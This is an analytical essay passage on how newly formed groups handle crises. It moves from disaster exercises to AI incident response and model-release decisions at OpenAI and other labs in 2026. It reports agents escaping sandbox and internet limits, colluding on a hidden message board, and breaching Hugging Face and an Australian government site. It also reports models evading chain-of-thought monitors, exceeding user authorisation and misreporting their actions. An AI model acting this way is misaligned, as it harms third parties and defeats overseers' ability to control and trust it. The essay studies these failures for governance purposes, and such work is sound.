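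In July 2004, about 300 officials spent several days planning the response to Pam, an imaginary hurricane that flooded New Orleans. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina did much of what the exercise had predicted. Some of the resulting plans were still unfinished, and the response was disastrous despite the exercise. An exercise can reveal that thousands of people have no way to leave a city, but someone still has to arrange transport for them.

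Researchers have rarely measured whether exercises improve the response to real disasters. They usually ask participants how much they learned or how confident they feel, and participants may feel confident because the organisers chose a problem the group could solve. A useful exercise should therefore include things that go wrong in real groups, such as an absent leader, a late specialist or a false report that everyone believes.

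Even brief practice together may help. In *Huddler*, Salehi, McCabe and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to write short advertisements in teams of three or four. Some teams stayed together for five ten-minute rounds, while the researchers reshuffled the others between rounds. They then published the advertisements and counted how often people clicked on them.

The two kinds of team showed no significant difference in the first three rounds, though nobody clicked on any of the advertisements in the first. In the fourth round, 0.9 percent of the people who saw the stable teams' advertisements clicked on them, compared with 0.5 percent for the reshuffled teams. In the fifth, the figures were 0.3 and 0.14 percent. The products differed between rounds, so the click rates can be compared only within each round. Writing an advertisement is also very different from managing a crisis. But everyone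 had practised the task for the same time, so the stable teams' advantage, which appeared within an hour, probably came from knowing each other.

### A small permanent core

Salehi and colleagues later built software that keeps a stable core of members and replaces absent ones with people who have worked with the rest before. Shapiro and Cummings had proposed something similar for the Pentagon in 1976, with a core that was expert in the process of handling a crisis. Its members would keep their ordinary jobs and meet regularly between crises. They would write and test procedures, train others to use them, and learn where to get information and whom to call. When a crisis threatened, the core would work full-time and bring in experts on the country or issue involved.

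A standing core team would address several weaknesses of ad hoc groups. Its members would know how to reach the rest of the organisation, keep a record and hand over to the next shift. They could also open the first meeting by saying what each specialist knows and asking for facts before preferences. Unlike a standing committee of experts on particular threats, the team would not have to guess what the next crisis will be.

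Nobody tested the proposal before Shapiro and Cummings recommended it, but American wildfire agencies use something similar. Their incident management teams consist of people with ordinary jobs in different agencies who train and deploy together, then take over large fires from local commanders who know the area. However, large wildfires are more alike than crises such as the Cuban missile crisis and a pandemic.

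Specialists might also go unheard, like Phlegar's latecomers, because they would be joining a core whose members already know each other well. The core decides which specialists to invite, and its members, as experts in process, may not see which one they need. If they think a cyberattack is purely technical, they may not call the lawyer who knows that the company must report it within days.

A core that rarely faces a crisis can lose its skills, and one that never changes can become as isolated as Katz's oldest research groups. Its members' regular managers may also refuse to release them, so the duty to attend has to be in writing. I still think the proposal is good if the core rehearses with the specialists it is likely to call, replaces some members from time to time, and leaves decisions about substance to people who understand the issue.

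The measures in this section deal with different failures, so one is a poor substitute for another.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Defined roles | People do not know who does what | Members defer to a role-holder who is wrong |
| Clear membership and a shared task | Work falls between roles | Groups stop helping one another |
| Incident Command System | Conflicting orders, overloaded leaders, poor handovers | Disagreement about aims, and outsiders who do not know the system |
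| Crew resource management | Silence about errors | Doubts about judgements with no clear standard |
| Instructions for discussion | Hasty compromise | Members defend a department's interests |
| Exercises | Plans and colleagues that nobody knows | Lessons that nobody acts on |
| Permanent core | No preparation, weak links to the organisation | Specialists who join late and go unheard |

### Making objection part of a role

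Most of these measures help a group carry out a plan, whether or not the plan is good. If everyone knows their job and trusts the others to do theirs, the group may act on a mistaken order faster. Having a role leads someone to question the plan only if questioning is one of the role's duties.

In the Incident Command System, the safety officer watches for danger to the responders and can stop an unsafe action without waiting for the commander's permission. This works because the duty is narrow and everyone agrees that a collapsing roof is a reason to leave. A leader could give other members similar duties. For instance, one person could check each factual assumption behind the preferred option.

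Appointing someone to argue against the plan as a whole is less reliable. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found that groups came up with more original ideas when a member actually held the opposing view than when someone was assigned to pretend to. People can dismiss an appointed critic because they know he would object to any plan.

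Before the Bay of Pigs, a group member assigned to check assumptions could have caught the mistake about the exiles' escape route. But reasonable people could disagree about whether to land at all. For that decision, Kennedy needed advisers who really opposed the landing and knew he wanted them to say so in front of Dulles and Bissell.

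## Teams assembled to respond to AI incidents

Many companies already have something like the permanent core that Shapiro and Cummings proposed, because intruders attack their computers so often. This core, called a computer security incident response team, investigates an attack, stops it and restores the systems. When a company's own AI model causes the damage, though, the team needs help from people it may never have worked with. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, faced this problem twice in 2026, after its models got into the systems of another technology company and of the Australian government.

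### How companies organise the response

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes widely used guidance on incident response. The 2012 edition described four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. In the current edition, from April 2025, NIST treats incident response as part of managing cybersecurity all year round and expects many people outside the security team to take part. Incident handlers work out what happened, while senior leaders may decide on drastic steps such as shutting down a critical service. Lawyers, press officers and the owners of the affected systems also have duties, and outside contractors may do some of the work.

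An incident response group is partly established and partly ad hoc. The handlers may work together every week but meet the company's press officer for the first time during a serious incident. For a 2017 study, Rick van der Kleij and colleagues interviewed people from five Dutch response teams, and noted that such teams often work ad hoc, under time pressure and closely with other teams. Interviews can reveal the problems responders notice but cannot measure how much responders' unfamiliarity with one another contributes to them.

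AI incidents call for additional kinds of specialist. Suppose a monitoring tool detects strange traffic inside an AI company's network. A security analyst may look for an intruder, while a researcher who trains models may recognise a model trying to cheat on a test. Lawyers and policy staff need to know which it is before they can advise on whom to tell. If the traffic reached another company, that company may hold the only evidence of what happened there. After its own incident, OpenAI concluded in a technical report that the behaviour of AI agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security. Recognising such behaviour can take experts in security, training and alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend).

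### Deadlines for reporting an incident

The group may have to report an incident before it fully understands it. Several rules already in force set deadlines.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | "Critical safety incidents" involving the most powerful AI models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
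| European Union code of practice for general-purpose AI, for companies that signed it | Serious incidents involving their most capable models | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| European Union NIS2 directive, for cloud providers and other important services | Significant cybersecurity incidents | A warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 |
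| US securities rules, for listed companies | Material cybersecurity incidents | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material |

The group has to classify the incident before it knows which deadline applies, so the lawyers need to hear from the model researchers on the first day. California's definition, for example, is fairly narrow. It includes loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, but a break-in that hurts nobody may not count unless it meets another part of the definition.

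Each reporting deadline runs from when the company learns or decides something. If one team sees signs of an incident weeks before anyone recognises what they mean, people can disagree about when the company discovered it. The NIS2 directive suits uncertain situations rather well because it lets a company send a short warning first and the details later.

### Three warnings inside OpenAI

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with computer tools. It intended to keep many of them apart from each other and off the internet. Some agents got round both restrictions and used an internal server as an unauthorised message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

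People at OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem on three occasions before the attack.

| Date | What they noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not learn of the message board |
| 27 June | Responders traced unusual network activity to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
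| 5 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server | They took the server offline and fixed the flaws they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July |

The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or realise how significant the agents' communication was, although on-call responders had connected the board with the test eight days earlier. The security team unintentionally wiped the board when it rebuilt the server, but the agents had a new one by 8 July.

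Separately, these events could pass for a cheating model, some odd traffic and a broken server, but together they suggested that agents were repeatedly cooperating to escape their restrictions. As in a hidden profile, the facts were scattered, but they were spread over six weeks and several teams, so running one meeting better would not have been enough to collect them.

In its technical report, OpenAI accepted that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, says they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

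The advice of 27 June may have been better than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI does not explain what reasons the on-call staff gave, which alternatives they considered or whether anyone disagreed. Without those facts, readers cannot judge the decision apart from its result.

All three dated alerts at OpenAI, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came at a weekend, and the attack on Hugging Face also began on a Saturday. For the first few hours of a weekend incident, the group often consists of whoever is on the rota, and they may not be the people who know most about the problem. OpenAI has not blamed staffing, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) includes, in its list of improvements, that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

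### How two companies discovered they had the same incident

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and had to respond without knowing who was behind it. It called in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. Its staff also tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked the data because it looked like an attack. They switched to a model they could run on their own computers and finished in hours, when the work would usually have taken days. SANS, an organisation that trains security staff, advises companies to have such a model tested beforehand, since a promise of special access may not help in an emergency.

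On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the intrusion. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert shortly after noon GMT on 19 July. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had collected, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the attack, and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this exchange his favourite detail, because OpenAI learned through a routine request that its own agents were responsible.

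In the first contact, on 17 July, OpenAI asked about the consequences for itself. In the second, on 20 July, it offered a specific piece of evidence that Hugging Face could compare with its own. Strangers in the murder-mystery experiments often skipped that kind of comparison. OpenAI had less evidence on 17 July than on 20 July, so an earlier comparison might have revealed nothing, but it would have taken little effort.

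OpenAI found the connection a week after the attack ended, told Hugging Face the same day, and told the public on 21 July. It describes its response as company-wide, with teams reporting regularly to executives. Outside lawyers and experts assisting them, including the security company CrowdStrike, also took part. OpenAI (2026) said in its first announcement that it was also regularly briefing its Safety and Security Committee, a board-level body that oversees its safety practices.

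Who had authority at each point is less clear. On 27 June, the on-call staff gave advice, but OpenAI does not explain whether they could also have ordered a stop. On 19 July, responders evidently could stop the test, since they began to do so. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can pause a run, isolate systems, notify affected parties or approve a restart, which suggests that not everyone knew this at the time.

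Even a clear order took time to carry out. OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym by 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models responsible. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July. The people who stop a model need to know everywhere it is running, and in a large company there may be no single person who knows.

Neither company says whether the people in these groups had worked together before, so it is impossible to tell from the published accounts whether newness slowed the response, helped it or made no difference.

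### Outside investigators with six days on site

OpenAI also brought in researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an unusual case of outsiders joining a crisis group late. The organisations agreed on the terms on 29 July. Three investigators then worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

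The investigators depended on OpenAI to find the evidence. OpenAI first gave them records of the work of about 285 agents, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI searched more broadly and supplied 1,196 records, some of which they already had. They didn't learn until their third visit that a word they had taken for a stage of a project was an agent's name. A single long visit might have left both the gaps and the misunderstanding in place, so returning with questions probably helped more than the extra hours alone.

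About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, far more than the three investigators could read, so they used other AI agents to analyse the messages and files. Most of these analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often accepted an attacking agent's view of events. METR could not rule out that they had been deliberately misleading. A team that delegates analysis in this way also has to judge how reliable the agents are.

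OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR stated that it had removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where the report noted it. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also disclosed that the investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. Torrance's finding that low-status members disagree more freely in temporary groups may not apply to outside investigators who hope to be invited back.

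The agreement excluded any assessment of the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, so METR's report provides no evidence of whether the human response was good. According to the news site The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including of how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months. Narrower inquiries can give the public basic facts sooner.

### Twelve weeks before Australia knew

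On 18 June, another OpenAI agent obtained non-public statistics from a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI says the agent accessed no personal health records. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the company learned of the breach in August, while reviewing earlier training after the Hugging Face attack. It notified the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month.

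Australia learned of the breach 84 days after it happened. At least 44 of those days passed before OpenAI knew about it, so better group discussion of the notification could not have shortened that part of the delay. The remaining delay was between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained this second part to an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports him saying that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that people at OpenAI had thought of the breach as a technical matter, so they wanted to contact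 technical staff and did not go straight to ministers.

Contacting an affected organisation is often the quickest way to establish the facts, because it has its own records. OpenAI had learned this on 20 July, when one exchange with Hugging Face settled what its own investigation had not. Waiting still had some merit while OpenAI searched about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, because a hasty warning could have named the wrong system or caused needless alarm. OpenAI eventually informed more than 100 organisations.

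Kwon's second reason concerns how the group defined the problem. A technical contact makes sense if the problem is a gap in a website. Australia's government also had to decide whether an American company's model had broken its laws and what to tell the public about a trusted institution. Someone who knew the Australian government might have pointed this out, but OpenAI has not said who made the decision or whether policy staff took part. Kwon's testimony also doesn't show whether those involved were new to one another, and both of his reasons could apply equally to a team of old colleagues.

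The Australian side may have had difficulties too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites emails and text messages that show delays and worries in Canberra. The government has since set up a task force to investigate and is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI supports. OpenAI now says it will notify affected parties even if it has only partial information. It told the New South Wales government about a later breach within 48 hours.

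### Engineers moved to new teams

Companies can also form new teams for the months of repair after an incident. OpenAI redirected staff to security, safety and alignment while it paused some training. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reassigned about 150 engineers in August 2026, bringing together people from different teams.

These engineers were probably not strangers in the way the laboratory participants were, since they shared an employer and its tools. But someone can know a company well and still not know which new colleague understands a particular system. Keeping small groups intact during such a move would preserve some knowledge of who understands what. Sending five people who have all worked together to five different teams separates ten familiar pairs. However, people who move together may keep talking mainly to each other, when the purpose of the move is to combine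 their skills with other people's.

The number of engineers does not measure how well the mixed teams worked. The studies of software projects give some reason to expect more defects at first, and security repairs are similar enough to ordinary programming for that result to be relevant. Repairs also last long enough for people to get to know each other, unlike the first hours of an incident.

### Which earlier findings apply

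The research on pooling information is the most useful here, but in the experiments everyone who held a fact was already in the group. At OpenAI, the team that had seen the message board in May was elsewhere in the company, so the problem was closer to the Pentagon's difficulty in finding out who had what. A leader announcing each member's expertise would not have solved it. Asking every research team on 5 July whether its agents had done anything similar in the past two months might have helped.

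Aviation offers a closer parallel for the decision of 27 June. First officers rarely challenged a captain's failure to act, because nothing marked the moment to speak. OpenAI has now set such a moment for the most severe alerts, by saying that the people on call should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Previously, a test continued unless someone had a reason to stop it. The rule also spares a junior responder from judging how a senior researcher will take the interruption. However, if most alarms are false, responders may start routinely dismissing them just before the deadline.

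The Incident Command System should help inside one company, where an incident commander can direct security staff, researchers and press officers. It works less well between companies. Nobody at OpenAI could give orders to Hugging Face, and their interests conflicted because OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face's systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent, and the companies cooperated closely. A victim that suspected malice might have shared its evidence only through lawyers.

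The benefits of familiarity were measured in repeated work, so they are harder to apply to these incidents, which were new to everyone. Security staff who have handled a hundred ordinary break-ins together may coordinate very well on a new kind of incident and still all make the same wrong first guess. The published accounts also show no sign of newgroup syndrome. OpenAI describes warnings that leaders never received or did not understand, rather than doubts that people kept to themselves.

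None of the earlier research dealt with an adversary this fast. Within a few hours of the first message on the new board, more than 50 agents had joined it and sent over a thousand messages. A group that needs an hour to gather on a Sunday will often be too late to stop something like this, however well its members know each other. OpenAI eventually wants its systems to shut down severe cases automatically. People would then choose the triggers in advance and decide afterwards whether to restart, with more time to disagree about both decisions.

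## Groups that decide whether to release an AI model

In a release decision, a company decides whether and when to make an AI model available, and with what restrictions. Unlike in an incident, nothing has gone wrong outside the company yet, so the group can prevent harm by waiting. But waiting is expensive because the company has spent heavily on the model, may have set a launch date and expects its rivals to release theirs soon. The team that built the model argues for releasing it, and much of the evidence against release comes late because testers need a nearly finished model.

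Most release decisions are not crises in Hermann's sense. The threat may be serious, but the company knows months ahead that it will have to decide and can move a deadline it set itself. A release decision is closest to a crisis when an alarming test result arrives a few weeks before launch.

### Approving a plan that already has a date

People who review a model are in a similar position to a new group that has to decide whether to approve an inherited plan, as Kennedy's advisers did before the Bay of Pigs. The plan's sponsors know it better than the reviewers do, and cancelling it creates problems of its own. The discussion can easily move from whether to go ahead to how to do it.

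The comparison with the Bay of Pigs fails in several ways. A company can release a model to a few customers first, restrict what it will do and withdraw it later, whereas Kennedy could not have tested the invasion on a small scale. Reviewers have test results and written thresholds, and they can learn from one release to the next. But they usually work for the company that will profit from the model, while Kennedy's newcomers had no part in designing the landing. Reviewers may therefore be hampered less by being new and more by their commitment to the product.

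A launch date can limit the time available for safety tests, as it reportedly did when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that July that the company had squeezed the model's main safety tests into about a week to meet a date its leaders had chosen. Employees said it had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

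The tests may still have been adequate, and one person involved told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete them. But a group that gets its results days before a launch has little time to ask for more testing. The testing procedure was also only a few months old, so it is hard to separate the effects of the deadline and inexperience.

### Who decides at four companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns the review of risky models to a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and the "Critical" threshold if it could open up a new route. Harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions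 of dollars in economic damage.

The review has two main steps. First, staff give the group a report on what the model can do, and the group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, has not crossed one, or needs deeper testing. If the model has crossed one, the group examines a second report on the safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes.

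OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can delay a release until its concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI (2025). SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices* reports that when the committee became independent in 2024, its chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and its other members were a technology executive, a retired general and a former Sony lawyer. The directors must consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over OpenAI's restructuring. One of OpenAI's sharpest critics told Fortune (2025) that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's committee could hire staff.

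Other companies divide the work differently. Under Anthropic's earlier policies, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the main decisions, then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. Google and Microsoft described their arrangements in safety frameworks published in February 2025.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Type of body |
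|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The company's leadership, with oversight by a board committee | Standing group whose members change |
| Anthropic, before its 2026 rewrite | Staff who assess the model and its safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Two fixed roles |
| Google, 2025 | Staff who test the model and plan the response | One or more safety councils | Standing councils |
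| Microsoft, 2025 | Staff who assess the model | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Fixed roles that can be delegated |

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around published Risk Reports. According to Anthropic (2026), the Trust has been able to request outside review of these reports since April and has had to approve the reviewers. This gives people outside management some control over who checks the company's work, though reviewing a report does not amount to approving a release.

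None of these groups is an ad hoc crisis group by the definition used so far, but a standing body can still contain many newcomers. Under OpenAI's original 2023 framework, the chief executive appointed the advisory group's members for a year at a time, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. If three members of a five-person group left at the end of the year, only one of the original ten pairs who had worked together would remain.

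The staff who supply the evidence may also change. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI was looking for a new head of preparedness to lead the technical work behind the framework. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had broken up the preparedness team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denies this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). If the Financial Times is right, the advisory group had to judge its most dangerous model yet just after the people who knew the tests best moved to other teams.

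Outsiders can learn little about disagreement inside these bodies. OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's decision and reasoning, but that record need not show who objected. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation. They can also report suspected breaches of the framework, and an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* provided for anonymous reports. Such channels are better suited to someone who thinks the company has broken a rule than to someone who thinks it has followed the rules but judged badly.

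OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations, requires staff to write down why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. This requirement addresses one of Janis's seven defects. It makes the group think about failure before the launch and gives it a reason to reopen the decision later without anyone having to admit a mistake.

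### GPT-6 Astra: a threshold nobody had crossed before

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

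Some critics thought OpenAI should have acted earlier. In July, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI and the founder of a watchdog group told Fortune (2026) that the models behind the Hugging Face attack already seemed to have met the Critical definition. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's specific questions about this.

The 2025 framework gave the reviewers little guidance for a Critical model. It required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the document on 18 August. OpenAI therefore had to work out what the standard required while preparing a model that would have to meet it, a task that would have been new even to reviewers who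 had worked together for years.

According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that the company still planned to release Astra but would take longer to do so safely. This left open when and how OpenAI would release the model, but a reviewer who opposed any release would have had to contradict Altman's public position. A leader who wants frank advice would do better to say that the company will release the model only if the evidence supports it.

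OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. New monitoring also added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. The delays and added cost suggest that OpenAI cared about more than its launch date, although the Hugging Face attack had put it under heavy public pressure.

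On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. In one test, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59 percent. In another test, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did.

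Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the release began two days later with a limited set of organisations, and that OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity features for trusted testers. The release began 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI also published a result that counted against releasing Astra. Companies monitor models partly by reading their "chain of thought", the text a model produces before it acts or answers. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could control this text better than Sol and was less likely to leave incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released the model anyway because its other tests suggested that Astra was less likely to break safety restrictions. That judgement is debatable because weaker monitoring also makes it harder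 to discover whether those tests were wrong.

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's own results, but the two organisations used different tests, so both could be right. It still matters a great deal whether OpenAI's reviewers had the institute's result before 3 September and how they interpreted it.

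Judging by what OpenAI published, the company avoided some of the defects Janis described. It looked for drawbacks in its preferred choice, restricted access and installed monitoring that could stop the model if it misbehaved. Readers can assess its arguments for the release, but OpenAI did not say in its September announcement who made the decision or whether anyone on the advisory group recommended waiting, so the discussion that led to the release cannot be assessed.

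### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that did not happen

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved model, in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. In tests, the model sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

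The problem was partly a trade-off. Earlier models tended to give up on difficult tasks, and GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent. But a persistent model may work around an obstacle when it should ask permission. The product team could truthfully say that the model had improved, and the safety team that it had become worse. Averaging their views into a single score would have hidden this conflict.

Commitment to a product evidently does not always outweigh safety concerns. The timing of OpenAI's decision makes it look more impressive. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*, the company gave up the release on the eve of its annual developer conference, on the day its rival Anthropic launched a new model.

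Several circumstances made refusing easier, however. Customers had only just received GPT-6 Astra, so refusing did not leave them with an old product. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. OpenAI had also halted training of its most capable models after an agent got round its internet restrictions on 20 September. OpenAI later said the halt lasted 11 days, so it may not have had time to retrain GPT-6.1 Astra before October.

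It is also unclear how OpenAI chose the standard that the model failed to meet. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had become harder to monitor, but not GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become less honest. There are good reasons to treat these faults differently, but a group that sets its standard after seeing the results can justify almost any decision.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards from training to release. They include "safety cases", which are written arguments that a model is safe enough for its next stage. These arguments require evidence that the model behaved well throughout training. This could help with the problem of late results, because reviewers who see a weakness early can ask for changes before anyone has scheduled the launch.

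### Outside assessors inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". OpenAI had already tried a version of this from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, which OpenAI says it has fixed. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October.

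On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
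- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

These assessors have knowledge that OpenAI's reviewers may lack, and their promotion does not depend on the launch. But as outsiders, they don't know which engineer remembers a failed test or which document is out of date. Employees learn such things largely through informal conversation, which the agreements restrict. Apollo's assessors can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages.

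OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. It does have legitimate secrets to protect. But an assessor can only ask for people she already suspects have relevant knowledge, and she may never have heard of the most useful person.

OpenAI had also recently fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders depend on a contact like him to tell them which people know what, so losing him could slow later assessors even if OpenAI gives them every document they request.

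Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation is not truly independent when the company controls so much of what the investigators see. The publication rules give the assessors some protection. Apollo's terms, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

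The assessors may have little influence on a particular release. Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI released Astra less than a month after its first warning about the model. Findings that arrive after a release can improve the next model's tests, but they come too late for the group's decision. OpenAI could give assessors a fixed time to present their unfinished findings to the advisory group before it makes a recommendation. They would then be less like the latecomers in Phlegar's experiment, whose facts the others tended to overlook.

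### Whether familiarity is the greater danger

Familiarity may be a greater concern than newness in groups that decide whether to release an AI model. Their members mostly have the same employer, often own shares in it, and have approved earlier models together. If the last five releases caused no disaster, rejecting the sixth on similar evidence may feel like an accusation against everyone who approved the others. The research groups Katz studied became isolated after years together, and a release committee could too.

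OpenAI's rules could encourage a mild version of this. Under the 2025 framework, the advisory group tries to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is sensible for small problems, but it may discourage members from recommending that the company abandon a release. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI can do this only if it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

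California has gone further, accusing OpenAI in a lawsuit of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A court has yet to rule on the allegation, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence against it.

Commercial commitment is probably the greater danger in ordinary release decisions, since the groups are largely established and the pressure is constant. It is not quite the same as cohesiveness, because two executives can dislike each other and both want the launch to succeed. It matters more whether members identify primarily with the reviewing group or with the division that needs the product. Replacing every member with another executive from the same company would make the group newer but no more independent.

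A group's newness probably matters more when a model crosses a threshold for the first time, when several reviewers have just changed, or when outsiders hold the most important evidence. All three may have been true to some degree at OpenAI in the second half of 2026. A company can reduce both dangers by keeping enough experienced reviewers to preserve knowledge of earlier decisions and by adding outsiders who have no stake in the launch and have time to learn how the company works.

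### Records that would allow a test

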